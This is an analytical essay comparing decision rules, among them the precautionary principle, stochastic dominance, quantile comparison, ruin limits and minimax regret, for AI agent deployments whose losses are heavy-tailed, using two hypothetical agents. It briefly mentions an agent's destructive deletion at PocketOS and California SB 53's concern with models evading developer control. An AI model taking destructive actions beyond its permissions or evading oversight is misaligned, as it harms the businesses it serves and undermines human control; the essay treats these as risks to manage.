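Suppose a company stakes all its capital every year on a project that has a 60% chance of tripling it and otherwise wipes it out. Its expected capital grows by a factor of 1.8 each year, so after ten years it is about 357 times the starting amount, but the chance that the company still exists is 0.6%. Almost nobody would want to maximise this mean, even though it exists and is easy to calculate.

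Taleb, Read and colleagues extend this reasoning to society in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They define ruin as a loss from which a system can't recover, and point out that small chances of ruin add up. A one-in-10,000 risk may seem acceptable once, but after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as exposures continue. They also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They would forbid any action that might cause such harm until its supporters prove that it is almost certainly safe.

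Taleb and his coauthors confine the precautionary principle to harms that are both fat-tailed and able to spread through a whole system. They argue that it doesn't apply to small amounts of nuclear power, where an accident does local, well-studied damage, but does apply to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. By this test, most agent deployments call for careful risk management rather than a ban. The PocketOS deletion was a disaster for one company and its customers, but such harm stays local even if it bankrupts the company.

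Repeated exposure to a small chance of ruin makes ruin almost certain eventually if that chance stays about the same. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves with each exposure, the total never exceeds 2%. An industry that learned fast enough to reduce its risk at that rate could keep taking risks without making ruin inevitable.

The claim that ruin is infinitely bad creates a worse problem, because it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. If every option carries some chance of ruin, including doing nothing, the argument forbids them all. For example, an agent that repairs security flaws for thousands of companies could shut them all down with a faulty repair, so the principle might forbid it. But without the agent, those companies would remain open to an attack that could also shut them all down. Choosing between these risks requires at least a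 rough comparison of their probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues reject the charge that their principle leads to paralysis. They reply that crossing the road is risky, but one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. That answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for choices where both options carry systemic risks. When supporters of genetically modified crops warn of famine, Taleb and colleagues compare them to people who recommend Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They blame hunger mainly on bad policy and, in the case of "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A, point to alternatives such as vitamin fortification. This reply works only if the alternatives reach the people who need them, and checking that is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

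Their practical advice is more convincing than their use of infinite costs. They recommend barriers that keep a failure from spreading, and prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention. For agents, barriers could mean using separate credentials for each customer's data and releasing updates to a few customers at a time. These measures make sense even if no one can calculate the probability of ruin.

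### Stochastic dominance

Some decision rules can be used without a mean. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely to do at least that well, and for some results it is more likely to. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first pays more when the coin lands heads.

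Nearly every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. Tarsney defends the view that this is the only requirement, so any undominated option is permissible. This rule ranks some pairs of options that both have infinite expected value. For example, it ranks a St. Petersburg game with $1 added to every prize above the original game, and a 10% chance of an infinite reward above a 1% chance.

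However, the rule often gives no guidance. On its own, it doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. It doesn't rank the two agents either, because A is less likely than B to exceed any given loss between $5,000 and about $292,000 but more likely to exceed any larger loss.

Tarsney answers that people are also uncertain about everything their choice doesn't affect. He imagines a man who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. But suppose his total will also rise or fall by a random number of years, usually in the thousands, whichever option he chooses. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates. In general, if this background uncertainty is large enough and its tails are at least as heavy as an exponential's, the option with the higher expected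 value dominates. Much more background uncertainty is needed when that option's advantage depends on tiny chances of extreme results, so people following the rule can still ignore the most far-fetched ones.

This defence helps a government more than a company. One of Tarsney's theorems, applied to a single failure with A's losses capped at $500 million, implies that B would dominate if the background typically varied by about $3 billion. A government's uncertainty about the rest of the economy could easily be that large, but a company worth $500 million has far less background uncertainty.

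### Comparing quantile by quantile

Chen and Wang propose another way to compare two losses whose means are both infinite. The analyst lines up the two distributions, subtracts one quantile from the other at each probability level, and averages the differences. For losses X and Y, the company prefers X if

∫₀¹ (VaR_p(X) − VaR_p(Y)) dp < 0.

A risk-averse company can first apply a function that gives extra weight to large losses.

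Suppose a revised version of agent A costs $1,000 less than the original in the cheaper half of its failures and $500 more in the other half. Both versions have an infinite mean loss, but the average difference between them is −$250, so the revised version is better. Comparing versions by their average difference in loss is therefore useful for judging small changes to an agent.

The method works badly when the tail indices differ. If one agent's losses start at $5 with a tail index of 0.79, and another's start at $5 million with an index of 0.80, the method selects the second agent because its quantiles are lower in the worst one in 10^379 cases. Nobody should pay millions of dollars per failure to avoid events that rare, and no data could establish the difference between 0.79 and 0.80.

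### Limits on large losses

A company can also choose a loss it couldn't tolerate and limit the probability of exceeding it. Suppose it allows no more than a 0.5% chance a year of a loss above $100 million. Agent A fails because its chance is 0.7%, while B passes because its cap makes such a loss impossible. A ruin constraint is the same rule with the loss threshold set at the company's whole value. A has about a 0.2% chance a year of losing $500 million or more, which gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one such loss over 50 years.

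These limits make sense even if the mean is infinite, but they still depend on the tail. A would pass the $100 million test if its tail index were 0.84 instead of 0.80, and 100 failures are too few to distinguish the two. A limit also doesn't account for how far losses exceed it. And if a company applied the test separately to ten agents, each could pass with a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit while the company faced about a 5% chance that at least one would.

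California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, also defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm instead of an expected loss. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

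This definition doesn't require regulators to estimate a mean, and it keeps deaths and money separate. But the law doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes "material". If agent A's losses could exceed the company's value, a loss would pass $1 billion about every 870 years, and regulators couldn't tell from the thresholds alone whether that is too often. The thresholds also treat a loss of $1.1 billion like one of $1 trillion, and leave out a failure that costs a thousand companies $900,000 each.

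### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a decision rule that uses no probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the result the best option would have had in the same circumstances. The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose A's failures cost $1 million in an ordinary year and $500 million in a disastrous one, while B's cost $4 million in either kind of year. The results below include the $6 million saving.

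| | Ordinary year | Disastrous year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy A | Gain of $5 million | Loss of $494 million | $496 million |
| Deploy B | Gain of $2 million | Gain of $2 million | $3 million |
| Deploy neither | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

The rule chooses B and rejects deploying nothing, which a simple ban on risk would allow. But the rule would still reject A if the disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the result depends on which disasters the analyst lists.

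Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which of the other options it selects. Suppose one agent earns $5 million in good years and nothing in bad ones, while another earns $1 million in good years and $3 million in bad ones. The rule selects the first, whose largest regret is $3 million, compared with $4 million for the second. Now add a third agent that loses $10 million in good years and earns $6 million in bad ones. The rule rejects the third agent, but adding it raises the first agent's largest regret to $6 million, so the rule now selects the second. This breaks one of the consistency conditions for rational choice listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which removing rejected options shouldn't make a permissible choice impermissible.

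### Which rules favour which agent

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest observed average | A | $75,000 per failure, compared with $200,000 |
| Lowest expected loss to the company | B | $4 million a year, compared with $4.6 million |
| Lowest 95% VaR per failure | A | $211,000, compared with $290,000 |
| Lowest 99% VaR per failure | B | $298,000, compared with $1.6 million |
| Stochastic dominance | Either | Each is safer over part of the range |
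| At most a 0.5% yearly chance of losing over $100 million | B | A's chance is 0.7% |
| At most a 0.1% yearly chance of losing the company | B | A's chance is 0.2% |
| Minimax regret | B | $3 million, compared with $496 million |

A wins only under rules that ignore roughly the worst 4% of failures or rely on a record too short to show them. B is the more sensible choice for this company because the company can survive B's worst year but can't be sure of surviving A's. B's advantage in expected loss is small and uncertain. B also costs $3 million more in an ordinary year, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results would be tempted by A.

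The best option may be to cap A's losses. If a control stopped every loss at $290,000, A would be no more likely than B to exceed any given amount, so it would dominate B. Its expected loss would fall to about $0.7 million a year.

### What buys the most safety

If the company can't set a cap that low, it could reduce the number of failures, lower the maximum loss by a smaller amount, or make the tail thinner. The table starts from agent A with a maximum loss of $500 million.

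| Change to A | Expected loss per year | Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million | 100-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.6 million | 0.72% | $67 million |
| Half as many failures | $2.3 million | 0.36% | $28 million |
| Maximum loss lowered to $50 million | $2.8 million | None | $50 million |
| Tail index raised from 0.8 to 1 | $1.3 million | 0.10% | $10 million |

Thinning the tail reduces the expected loss and the 100-year loss the most, and it may not take a dramatic change. If a loss keeps doubling until someone stops it, cutting the average time to stop it by a fifth would raise the tail index from 0.8 to 1. However, the company would need hundreds of large losses to measure the change and check that it worked.

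Failures are common, so the company could confirm within a few years that their number had halved. But halving them wouldn't change the largest possible loss or the share of failures that are disasters.

Capping losses at a lower maximum reduces the average loss less here, but it is the only change that rules out the largest losses, provided the cap always holds. Engineers can test the cap directly by trying to make the agent exceed its permissions. A company that one loss could destroy should put a tested cap first, then faster shutdown. Reducing ordinary failures is worth doing for its own sake, but a falling failure count isn't a reason to raise the cap.
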